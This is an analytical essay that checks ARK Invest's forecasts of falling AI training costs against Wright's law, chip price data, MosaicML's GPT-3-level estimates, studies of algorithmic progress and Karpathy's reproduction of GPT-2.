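# ARK Invest's forecast that AI training costs fall about 70 percent a year

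## Wright's law and ARK's first estimates, 2020 to early 2022

ARK Invest is an American investment manager that specialises in what it calls disruptive innovation. Since 2017 it has published a yearly research report, *Big Ideas*, with forecasts for technologies such as electric cars, gene sequencing and artificial intelligence. *Big Ideas 2023*, published in January 2023, forecast that the cost of training an AI model would fall by 70 percent a year until 2030. Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, before anyone uses the model. The firm's example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. In the notes to its podcast, *FYI*, ARK put the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. If that cost fell by 70 percent a year, it would be about $30 in 2030.

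People use "training cost" for two different quantities. Fixed-capability cost, which has fallen, is the cost at a given date of training a model that matches an older one, such as GPT-3. Frontier cost, which has risen, is the cost of training the most compute-intensive models of that date. A laboratory that can get GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the old price tends to spend the savings, and much more, on a larger model. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing as a landmark model of 2012, which is roughly fivefold growth every year. ARK's 70 percent annual decline applies only to fixed-capability cost, so reading it as a forecast of what AI companies will spend would wrongly suggest that their spending will fall.

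### How to price a training run

The cost of a run is the amount of arithmetic in it divided by the amount of arithmetic that a dollar buys. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model the total is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

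The amount of computation a dollar buys depends on the chip's speed, the share of that speed used in training, and the hourly price. Suppose a chip sustains 30 trillion FLOP a second and rents for $1.50 an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and training GPT-3 costs about $4.4 million, close to ARK's figure for 2020. This estimate covers only the final run and excludes experiments, failed runs and salaries.

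Fixed-capability cost can therefore fall in two ways. Computing can get cheaper, through faster chips, lower rents or software that keeps the chips busier, or researchers can find methods that reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, which is called algorithmic progress. The effects multiply, so halving both the price of computing and the FLOP required cuts the cost to a quarter. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *AI and Efficiency*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had halved every 16 months since 2012. That alone lowers the cost by 41 percent a year if the price of computing stays the same.

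### Wright's law

Wright's law is the rule that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft. As a formula,

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units that manufacturers have made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply costs fall. The learning rate, meaning the percentage by which unit cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). The usual textbook figure for aircraft labour is about 20 percent. If the 100th aircraft of a type takes 10,000 hours to build, the 200th takes 8,000, the 400th 6,400 and the 800th 5,120. Engineers often quote the complement instead, so the "85% learning curve" for cars in ARK Invest's *Wright’s Law Predicts Tesla’s Gross Margin* is a learning rate of 15 percent.

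There is no date anywhere in this formula. To turn it into a yearly decline, a forecaster has to add a growth rate for cumulative production. If cumulative production grows g-fold in a year, it doubles log₂ g times, and the yearly decline is

1 − (1 − learning rate)^(log₂ g)

Solar panels, for example, have had a learning rate of 20 percent for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curve*. In the data that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) collected for *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, cumulative production grew by about 37 percent a year. That is slightly less than half a doubling, so under Wright's law the price should fall by about 10 percent a year, close to the measured 11 percent. For the price to fall by 70 percent a year at the same learning rate, cumulative production would have to grow 42-fold every year. Under Wright's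 law, very fast declines therefore require a much higher learning rate, much faster growth in production, or both.

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that data can fit Wright's law even if costs don't fall because people learn from making more. Suppose cost falls exponentially with time, as e^(−μt), and cumulative production Q grows exponentially, as e^(rt). Eliminating t makes cost proportional to Q^(−μ/r), which is Wright's law with b = μ/r, regardless of why costs fell.

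Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked how often this happens in 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. For successive past years, they fitted competing formulas to the data up to that year and scored the forecasts against what followed. Wright's law did best, but a plain exponential in time, which they call Moore's law, was close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted b was close to μ/r, consistent with Sahal's argument. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

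Lafond's group reached a similar result with 51 technologies and a different statistical model. Wright's law came out only slightly ahead, even though Lafond and colleagues fed it the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster has. They also derived how wrong such forecasts should be. When production grows steadily, the variance of the error in log cost, τ years ahead, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

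where K is the year-to-year scatter and m is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and with little data it dominates. Take the scatter that they measured for transistors, K = 0.24, and a forecast eight years out. With ten yearly changes to go on, one standard error is a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. With two yearly changes it is a factor of about 4.6, and this assumes that the trend itself never bends.

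The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth of production changes. If chip purchases stall, costs stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under a plain exponential. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels can use this link between production and cost, provided production does cause the savings. The case for applying Wright's law to AI training is weaker. Nagy's group included only technologies whose unit stayed the same over the years. Chips, or the computing they deliver, can be counted that way, but it is hard to say what the equivalent unit would be for algorithmic progress, where a single good idea can halve the FLOP needed without anyone having produced more of anything.

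### Yearly declines as multiples

ARK has stated its estimates as annual percentage declines, which can make large differences in speed look small when the percentages are high. Training that costs a dollar now would cost 40 cents a year later at a 60 percent decline and 30 cents at a 70 percent decline. After eight years, it would cost ten times as much at the slower rate as at the faster one.

| Yearly decline | Times cheaper after one year | Time to halve | Times cheaper after eight years |
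|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.4 | 24 months | 16 |
| 37% | 1.6 | 18 months | 40 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 9 months | 1,500 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 7 months | 15,000 |
| 75% | 4 | 6 months | 66,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 months | 100 million |

The top row is Moore's law, a doubling of transistors every two years, treated here as a halving of cost. Few technologies have fallen in cost as fast as the rates near the bottom of the table. In Lafond and colleagues' data on 51 technologies, unit costs fell by about 36 percent a year for DRAM memory chips, 39 percent for transistors and 45 percent for hard disks, which had the fastest decline.

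### The 2020 estimate: tenfold a year

For its first estimates of AI training cost, ARK plotted cost against date and did not use Wright's law. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2020* (February 2020) reported a hundredfold fall in roughly two years. The same report applied Wright's law to battery cells, with cost falling 18 percent per doubling of cumulative production, and to a century of car manufacturing.

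James Wang, the analyst behind that chapter, expanded on the argument in May in ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving at 50x the Speed of Moore’s Law* (2020). His example was ResNet-50, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, which cost about $1,000 to train on a public cloud in 2017 and about $10 in 2019. Wang put the decline at roughly tenfold a year and expected the cost to reach $1 by the end of 2020. The figures came from DAWNBench, a Stanford contest in which teams trained a network to a set accuracy as quickly or cheaply as they could. They are therefore fairly good measures of the cost of a fixed capability, though they reflect competitors' best efforts rather than what ordinary users paid.

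The yearly rate is much less certain than the hundredfold fall. ARK Invest attributed a 16-fold gain to chips and systems over three years, and an 8-fold gain to newer software frameworks and training methods. Together these give a 128-fold gain, close to the hundredfold fall in cost. If both gains took three years, however, costs fell about fivefold a year, a yearly decline of 80 percent instead of 90. The fall may not have been steady either. Howard (2018), in *Training ImageNet in 3 Hours for $25*, had already reported a price within a factor of three of the 2019 figure. If his run is comparable with ARK's series, most of the hundredfold fall came in the first year.

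Part of the gain also probably could not recur. Over those years teams made a one-time move from older graphics processors to Nvidia's Volta generation and Google's TPUs, chips with circuits designed for deep learning. The saving came from getting more work out of each hour of rent, not from cheaper chips. Wang noted that the price of Nvidia's data-centre processor had tripled over three generations, and that Amazon had not lowered the rent on its V100 machines since 2017.

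The "50x" in the title seems to come from dividing a hundredfold gain in two years by Moore's twofold gain in the same time. This is an odd way to compare speeds, since the answer changes with the length of the period. In the same article, Wang wrote that the computing used for training was growing tenfold a year, as fast as the cost was falling, but he described this as five times the rate of Moore's law. Measured in doublings, both rates are between six and seven times that of Moore's law.

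Wang expected the pace to slow. He compared AI with the first decade of Moore's law, when transistor counts doubled every year before slowing to half that rate, and wrote of "decades of slower but sustained growth ahead". News coverage soon also used training cost in its other sense, the expense of training sophisticated models. VentureBeat's *ARK Invest*, a report on the article, repeated the hundredfold decline but also noted that such models remained prohibitively expensive to train in the cloud.

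### From 37 percent to 60 percent

By January 2021 the firm's number was far lower. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2021* (2021) said that advances in hardware and software had been cutting training costs by 37 percent a year. It cited Hernandez and Brown for the underlying data series, but their estimate for algorithmic progress alone was 41 percent a year, so a figure that also covers hardware should be higher. A 37 percent annual decline equals a halving every 18 months, a period people often quote for Moore's law, and the number may describe only one of the two sources of savings.

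On the same slide, ARK Invest forecast that frontier cost would rise a hundredfold, from roughly $1 million to more than $100 million by 2025, because model size was growing tenfold a year. Combined with a 37 percent annual decline in costs, that growth would have multiplied the frontier cost about 10,000-fold in five years. ARK was evidently assuming a slowdown. A note to the chart describes the lower end of its range as the outcome if progress slows, and the upper end is labeled "$1B+". The level of these costs was also uncertain. ARK used cloud providers' list prices and warned that actual costs might be up to ten times lower, a difference equal to five years of decline at 37 percent a year.

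*Big Ideas 2022*, published early that year, contained the first forecast in the form that ARK would keep. The firm expected the cost of training a neural network to halve every nine months through 2030, a decline of 60 percent a year. It attributed roughly half of the decline to computing hardware and half to software and model architecture. Since the two effects multiply, an equal split means that each lowers the cost by 37 percent a year, the same figure as in 2021.

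Split into hardware and software, the 2022 forecast looks more reasonable than its headline rate of 60 percent a year. A 37 percent decline for hardware falls between the historical rates for DRAM and transistors, and a 37 percent decline for software is slightly slower than the one Hernandez and Brown had measured. The horizon is more doubtful, since both trends would have to hold for eight more years, and the evidence on software came from image recognition, not language models. ARK had also changed its estimate considerably in a short time, from 90 percent a year to 37 and then to 60. At 60 percent a year, the $450,000 that ARK later gave as the 2022 cost of GPT-3's performance would fall to just under $300 in 2030, ten times the figure that ARK would publish a year later.

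## How ARK built the 70 percent forecast, late 2022 to 2024

### The chip model

Two months before it published the 70 percent figure, ARK released a cost model for AI chips, and the hardware part of the forecast seems to come from it. The model covers five generations of Nvidia's data-centre processors. ARK Invest (2022) rated each chip's performance in relative compute units (RCUs), with the 2014 K80 set at 1. It then estimated what a buyer pays for the chip plus three years of power, cooling and other overhead, and divided that total by the RCUs. Nvidia does not publish its prices, so the prices are ARK's estimates. The last column below is calculated from ARK's figures.

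| Chip | Year | RCUs | Cost over three years | Cost per RCU | Yearly decline since the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1 | $11,408 | $11,408 | – |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | $15,840 | $5,280 | 32% |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | $18,408 | $1,601 | 45% |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | $23,544 | $620 | 38% |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | $34,452 | $59 | 69% |

Over the eight years, the cost per RCU fell by 48 percent a year. To fit Wright's law, ARK also estimated how many RCUs the industry had produced, partly from Nvidia's financial statements. It found that the cost fell by 37.5 percent each time cumulative production doubled. For both rates to hold, cumulative production must have grown about 2.6-fold a year.

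A learning rate of 37.5 percent is nearly twice that of solar panels, but the choice of unit could explain much of the difference. An RCU is a unit of performance, so a faster chip counts as more units. Suppose Nvidia sold the same number of chips at the same price every year, and each year's chips were twice as fast as the previous year's. The cost per RCU would halve every year. Cumulative RCUs would soon double every year too, and the data would show a learning rate of 50 percent even though annual chip production had not grown. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that making more chips lowers the cost.

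ARK extended its curve and forecast that the performance of a K80 would cost 5 cents in 2030. A decline of 48 percent a year would only lower the cost from $59 to about 31 cents. Reaching 5 cents requires a decline of about 59 percent a year, so ARK was assuming that progress would speed up. At the same learning rate, cumulative RCUs would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year. If that growth were steady, yearly spending on chips would rise by about 50 percent a year, compared with 37 percent in the period the model was based on. ARK did expect spending to grow rapidly, and forecast $1.7 trillion of AI hardware revenue in 2030.

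Five chips are also very little data. Applying the error formula of Lafond and colleagues to the four two-year steps in the table gives one standard error for 2030 as a factor of about 7.5 in either direction. Around a central estimate of 31 cents, the range is 4 cents to $2.30. ARK's 5 cents is just inside the optimistic end.

### The H100 entry

The cost per RCU fell by 38 percent a year up to the A100. Adding the H100 alone raises the average annual decline to 48 percent, because ARK rated it at 15 times an A100.

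The source of the 15 is unclear. ARK also listed each chip's peak speed, and through 2020 its ratings follow those speeds fairly closely. The A100, for example, had 36 times the K80's peak speed and a rating of 38. But the H100 had 230 times the K80's peak speed and a rating of 587. ARK also wrote that 8-bit arithmetic makes the H100 up to nine times faster than its predecessor, which is still less than 15. If ARK had rated the H100 at 230, the decline from 2014 to 2022 would be 42 percent a year.

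Even the gain in peak speed comes partly from using shorter numbers, which chips process faster. The K80's peak speed is for 32-bit numbers, the next three chips' speeds are for 16-bit numbers, and the H100's is for 8-bit numbers. Researchers found that neural networks tolerate the loss of precision, but this gain cannot go on for long because only a few bits are left to remove.

MosaicML, a start-up that sold software and computing for training models, published a direct comparison of A100s and H100s in June 2023, before the data company Databricks bought it. Its researchers had moved a language model from A100s to H100s partway through training. According to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, each chip then processed 2.44 times as much data. The researchers were still checking whether training with 8-bit numbers worked reliably on the H100s. If an H100 is worth 2.44 A100s, it counts as about 93 RCUs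 at $372 each, and the cost per RCU fell about 35 percent a year from 2014 to 2022. At that pace, a K80's performance would cost about $12 in 2030.

The 2.44 figure probably understates the H100's eventual performance, because the team was using just over 35 percent of the chip's peak speed, compared with more than 46 percent on the A100s, and expected the software to improve. But MosaicML charged $5.00 an hour for an H100 and $2.50 for an A100, so its customers got only 22 percent more computing for their money. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has since risen by about 49 percent a year, which is equivalent to a 33 percent yearly decline in cost. That is much closer to 35 percent than to the 59 percent ARK needed.

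### From $4.6 million to $30

*Big Ideas 2023* put ARK's earlier forecast of the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level in 2022, $740,000, next to a new estimate of the "actual" cost, $450,000. The forecast was based on the 2020 cost of $4.6 million falling 60 percent a year, the rate in *Big Ideas 2022*. By ARK's figures, the cost was about 40 percent below its forecast, which is a respectable reason to raise the forecast rate of decline.

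The fall from $4.6 million to $450,000 over two years is a decline of 69 percent a year. The forecast of $30 for 2030 amounts to that pace continuing for eight more years, whatever role Wright's law had in the calculation.

ARK also forecast the hardware and software parts of the decline separately, but together they imply a decline of about 77 percent a year, not 70. It expected hardware costs to fall by 57 percent a year and software improvements to cut costs by 47 percent a year. After one year, 43 percent of 53 percent of the cost would remain, or about 23 percent. Over eight years the difference is large. At 77 percent a year, the $450,000 would shrink to about $3.

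ARK may have rounded its headline down out of caution. It may also have made a mistake, because the numbers would fit if hardware costs fell *to* 57 percent of their previous level each year instead of *by* 57 percent. But the chip model requires a decline of about 59 percent, so ARK probably did mean a fall of 57 percent. In that case, its estimates for the separate parts implied a faster decline than its headline forecast.

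### Where the two starting figures came from

The 70 percent figure nearly matches the change between two estimates, so any error in either one matters. Neither estimate is a price that someone actually paid for a model.

OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-3 cost. Chuan Li calculated the $4.6 million figure in 2020 in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written for Lambda, a company that rents out graphics processors. He assumed a single V100 running at 28 trillion FLOP a second, which would take 355 years to train GPT-3, and a rent of $1.50 an hour, the lowest he could find. The calculation leaves out the time chips lose exchanging data, although GPT-3 was too large for one chip (its parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes, and the largest chip memory at the time was 48 gigabytes).

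Li called 28 trillion the V100's theoretical speed, but that figure excludes the chip's tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that dominate training. With them the peak is 112 trillion, though Li noted that real programs got much less than the full benefit. No training run reaches the peak, so a quarter of it may be a fair guess at what a team achieved in 2020. If OpenAI had managed 40 percent of the peak, as MosaicML reported doing two years later on newer chips, GPT-3 would have cost about $2.9 million. The decline to $450,000 would then be 61 percent a year, almost exactly ARK's earlier forecast.

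The $450,000 comes from MosaicML. Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, published it in the autumn of 2022 as the cost of reaching "GPT-3 quality", but they had not trained the model. They had measured how fast their system ran on 256 A100s and worked out the price of a full run. For the quality, they relied on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind that predicts a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

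L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to past training runs. Adding either parameters or tokens lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. For a given amount of computing, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. Venigalla and Li put GPT-3's numbers into the formula and got a loss of 2.078. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens, the formula gave a slightly better loss of 2.071, with 65 percent less computing.

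This change of recipe alone cuts the cost by a factor of 2.9. Cheaper and better-used computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.6. Over two years, the recipe lowers the cost by 41 percent a year, most of the 47 percent that ARK expected from software. But a laboratory can correct a bad balance between parameters and tokens only once. A software gain of 47 percent a year until 2030 means reducing the computing another 160-fold, which would take almost five more discoveries of the same size. Starting from GPT-3 also made the decline look faster, because its designers had, in hindsight, wasted so much of their computing.

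Venigalla and Li said openly that the model's quality was a projection. They promised an update and pointed to AlexaLM, a 20-billion-parameter model that had outperformed GPT-3 with a similar recipe. ARK added the label "actual" to the number.

### What MPT-30B cost

MosaicML trained a 30-billion-parameter model, MPT-30B, switching to H100s partway through, and released it in June 2023. This is the closest thing to a test of the $450,000 estimate, but the training run was longer than the one MosaicML had priced. It used one trillion tokens in the main phase and another 50 billion to teach the model to handle longer texts.

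The cost follows from the published figures. The main phase took 6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP a second. At 46 percent of that speed, the phase takes about 348,000 chip-hours, which cost about $870,000 at $2.50 an hour. Pricing the last 50 billion tokens the same way brings the total to roughly $910,000.

| | Lambda's GPT-3 estimate (2020) | MosaicML's projection (2022) | MPT-30B, main phase (2023) |
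|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 610 billion | 1 trillion |
| FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Chip | V100 | A100 | A100 |
| FLOP per dollar | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cost | $4.6 million | $450,000 | $870,000 |
| Did anyone train it at this price? | No | No | Yes, at list prices |

MPT-30B cost nearly twice the projected amount and beat GPT-3 on six of the nine measures that Databricks could compare, using scores from the original GPT-3 paper. That was a narrow win for a model trained on 64 percent more data than the Chinchilla formula had called for. Most of the extra cost came from the longer training run. The rest came from computing prices, which were slightly higher in June 2023 than Venigalla and Li had assumed the year before.

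Judging by MPT-30B, the cost of GPT-3's performance fell from $4.6 million to $870,000 in three years, or about 43 percent a year. ARK's older forecast of 60 percent a year would have put it at about $290,000 by then. I would not rely heavily on the 43 percent figure, because the run gives only an upper limit on the cost in mid-2023. MPT-30B's designers put a lot of computer code into its training data and made it much better at programming, which the nine measures may not capture, and another team could have matched GPT-3 for less. The run does undermine the idea that $450,000 was an observed price in 2022, and therefore the claim that the cost had already fallen faster than forecast.

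### The revision to 75 percent

A year later, in *Big Ideas 2024*, ARK Invest (2024) raised the forecast decline to 75 percent a year through 2030. This time the hardware and software rates match the overall rate. Hardware costs would fall by 53 percent a year and software would cut the remaining cost by 47 percent, which leaves 0.47 × 0.53, or about 25 percent, of the previous year's cost. Applied to the 2022 cost of $450,000, the new rate gives about $7 in 2030, compared with $30 at the earlier 70 percent rate.

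ARK's headline rate rose even though its underlying forecasts had become slightly less optimistic. It had lowered its hardware figure from 57 to 53 percent and kept software at 47, so the combined rate, calculated the same way both times, fell from 77 to 75 percent. Much of the apparent acceleration came from correcting the arithmetic. The new rate is still inconsistent with another page of the same report, where ARK expected training costs to fall more than 40,000-fold by 2030, apparently counting from 2023. A decline of 75 percent a year for seven years gives a 16,000-fold fall, while a 40,000-fold fall requires 78 percent a year.

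In its 2024 charts, ARK also fitted algorithmic progress into Wright's law by plotting the computing needed to train a model against the cumulative number of RCUs. This treats better training methods as a result of making more chips, which is somewhat plausible because researchers with more computing can run more experiments. But both trends were rapid over the same years, so Sahal's argument applies here too, and the fit does not show that one caused the other.

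ARK's account of the next year's gains is weaker. It forecast that training performance would improve more than fivefold between 2023 and 2024, and its chart lists "Chinchilla Optimal Scaling" as one contribution. MosaicML's $450,000 figure already included that saving, so ARK would be counting it twice for a model of GPT-3's level. Of the four other innovations on the slide, only FlashAttention-2, a faster way of computing one of the main steps in a language model, directly lowers the cost of a training run. ARK credited it with a 2.8-fold speedup. Speculative decoding makes a finished model answer faster, better prompts improve its answers, and training on human feedback improves its writing.

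ARK has continued to publish the 75 percent figure since then, but has come to present it as an observation instead of a forecast. In ARK Invest's *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright’s Law’s Cost Curve, & More* (2025), a January newsletter, the analyst Frank Downing wrote that ARK "observes" training costs falling at this rate, with about half of the decline coming from hardware. For details he referred readers to *Big Ideas 2024*, where the 75 percent was a forecast. His new hardware example, the extra memory in Nvidia's H200 chip, concerned the cost of running models, not training them.

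Cathie Wood, ARK's founder, was still using the number in May 2026. In the transcript of the Milken Institute panel *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), she said training costs were "down 75 percent" and gave a learning rate of 54 percent for hardware and software combined. At that learning rate, cumulative production would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to produce a 75 percent decline. She was answering the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who had objected that costs could hardly be coming down when total capital spending on AI was "off the charts", but her figures were for unit costs.

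## The cost of matching an older model, 2023 to 2026

### The price of computing

ARK's forecasts required hardware costs to fall by 53 to 57 percent a year, but since 2023 they have fallen by about 33 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute updated in November 2026, still puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, which is equivalent to that 33 percent fall in cost. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent, and even 66 percent growth would lower costs by only 40 percent a year.

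Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, the average gain is also 49 percent a year, with Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offering about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016.

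People who train a modest model usually rent their chips, and ARK based its $450,000 figure for 2022 on rental prices. Rents have risen recently. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents and attributed it to a surge in demand for AI services. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October, customers of specialist cloud companies were paying $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. These indices cover different kinds of contract, so they are better evidence that rents rose than of exactly how much.

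The cost of renting computing power has fallen more slowly than chip prices suggest. In January 2026, a training run discussed below achieved about 494 trillion FLOP a second on each H100. At $2.74 an hour per chip, a dollar buys 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, against 2.4 × 10¹⁷ in MosaicML's 2022 projection, a decline in cost of about 22 percent a year. If anything, the H100 figure overstates the decline, because the run used only eight chips in one machine and lost little time to communication.

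### How fast training methods improve

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is about 2.8 times a year, meaning that each year the same performance takes 2.8 times fewer FLOP. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and let time lower the loss as well:

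L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the date in years, and a and b measure how quickly the loss falls for a given number of parameters or tokens. Improvement at rate a has the same effect as increasing the number of parameters at a rate of a/α per year, and improvement at rate b has the same effect as increasing the number of tokens at a rate of b/β per year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so efficiency grows at the sum of these two rates. In the best fit, the FLOP requirement halves every 8.4 months. People often round this to eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of between 1.8 and 6.4 times a year.

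The fit cannot easily separate better methods from bigger budgets, since methods improved and budgets grew over the same years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the gains from better methods by experiment. They trained small models with and without individual innovations, and all the innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Then they trained models of several sizes and found that one improvement grew with scale: the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Extrapolated to the larger training budgets of 2023, their accounting gives a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain might be only 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year.

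This matters for ARK's forecast because the biggest items in that accounting can't lower the cost of matching GPT-3 after 2022. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, but GPT-3 was already a transformer. Choosing the right balance of parameters and tokens contributed a factor of 3.7, but MosaicML's $450,000 figure already included that saving. The remaining items together contributed a factor of 2.6. If software has kept cutting the cost at near its historical pace, most of the savings must have come from changes Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and the main candidate is better training data.

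The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible, gives some evidence on this. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Nearly all of the speedup came from using about 28 times fewer FLOP. Measuring the gain over only the contest's 22 months would overstate the rate of progress, because the starting point was essentially a 2019 design and many of the records used ideas that researchers had published since then. Over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is 1.6 times a year.

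The contest keeps the training data fixed. Better data and better use of it might add another factor of ten, which would raise the rate to a factor of 2.2 a year. The estimate of ten is based on a later reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which matched the original's score on a common-sense test with fewer than 10 billion training tokens. The original probably processed around 100 billion, but OpenAI never published the number, so this is the least certain part of the estimate.

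Multiplying the two gains may also overstate the total. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using representative designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better designs alone gave a 3.7-fold saving and better data alone a 12-fold saving, which multiply to 44. But combining the 2025 design with the 2025 data gave only about a 15-fold saving, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han warn that their largest runs, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, were too small to show improvements that help at larger scales.

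Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale and found rates above the 2024 estimate, though broadly consistent with it. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led both studies, gave a best guess of 10 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* goes higher still. These figures mostly concern matching recent models that are far more capable than GPT-3, and they include gains from the later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Ho also makes a comparison more relevant to GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice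 exam covering 57 subjects, from which he infers a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

### Combining hardware and software

The table applies three of these software rates to MosaicML's 2022 figure of $450,000, first with hardware costs falling 33 percent a year and then with them falling 22 percent, as they did for renters.

| Software gain per year | Total yearly decline, at chip prices | GPT-3-level cost in 2026 | Total yearly decline, at rents | GPT-3-level cost in 2026 |
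|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (speedrun, fixed data) | 58% | $14,000 | 51% | $26,000 |
| 2.2× (speedrun, better data) | 70% | $3,900 | 64% | $7,200 |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 76% | $1,500 | 72% | $2,800 |

At ARK's forecast rate of 70 percent a year, the cost falls to about $3,600 in 2026, well inside this range. ARK was too optimistic about hardware, but it may have underestimated software savings, which it expected to cut costs by 47 percent a year, or a factor of 1.9. The two errors could roughly cancel out.

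The projected cost depends as much on the starting point as on the rate of decline. MPT-30B, a model that MosaicML actually trained, cost about $870,000 in 2023. If that cost fell 70 percent a year for three years, it would reach about $24,000, nearly seven times ARK's figure.

These rates can also be combined only roughly. The hardware trend covers 2023 to 2025, while Ho and colleagues' software trend covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the move to transformers. The speedrun models are less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. Epoch AI uses the chips' peak speeds, so combining the rates may omit or double-count changes in how well software uses the hardware.

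### Repeating GPT-2

Repeating a training run avoids the problem, because it gives the full cost of both the original run and the new one. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has done this for the full-size GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy puts the original cost at $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 he trained a model that scored slightly higher on CORE, a metric that combines 22 tests. The run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost $73, at $24 an hour for all eight.

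The cost fell 590-fold in seven years, or 60 percent a year. Karpathy took the original hours from a Reddit thread and a model description, not from OpenAI's accounts. If the $43,000 is off by a factor of two in either direction, the yearly decline is still between 56 and 64 percent.

Hardware accounts for a fairly small part of the drop in cost. At peak speed, a dollar bought about six times as many FLOP on the H100s as on the 2019 devices, so computing got 23 percent cheaper a year, close to the annual decline in the cost of rented computing since 2022. The remaining factor of 94 came from better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips. Together, these reduced the cost by a factor of 1.9 a year, almost exactly what ARK had assumed for software.

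The cost kept falling after January. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the log of Karpathy's project, shows training time falling to 1.80 hours by 9 March, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a run of 1.65 hours on 14 March. That is 13.2 H100-hours, or about $40 at the same rent, and it raises the average decline since 2019 to about 63 percent a year. About half of the time saved since January came with a single change of dataset. An AI agent found some of the later improvements by running its own experiments on smaller models. ARK had said that 8-bit numbers could make an H100 up to nine times faster, but switching most of the arithmetic to them cut training time by only about 4 percent. This was partly because the model learned slightly less from each step.

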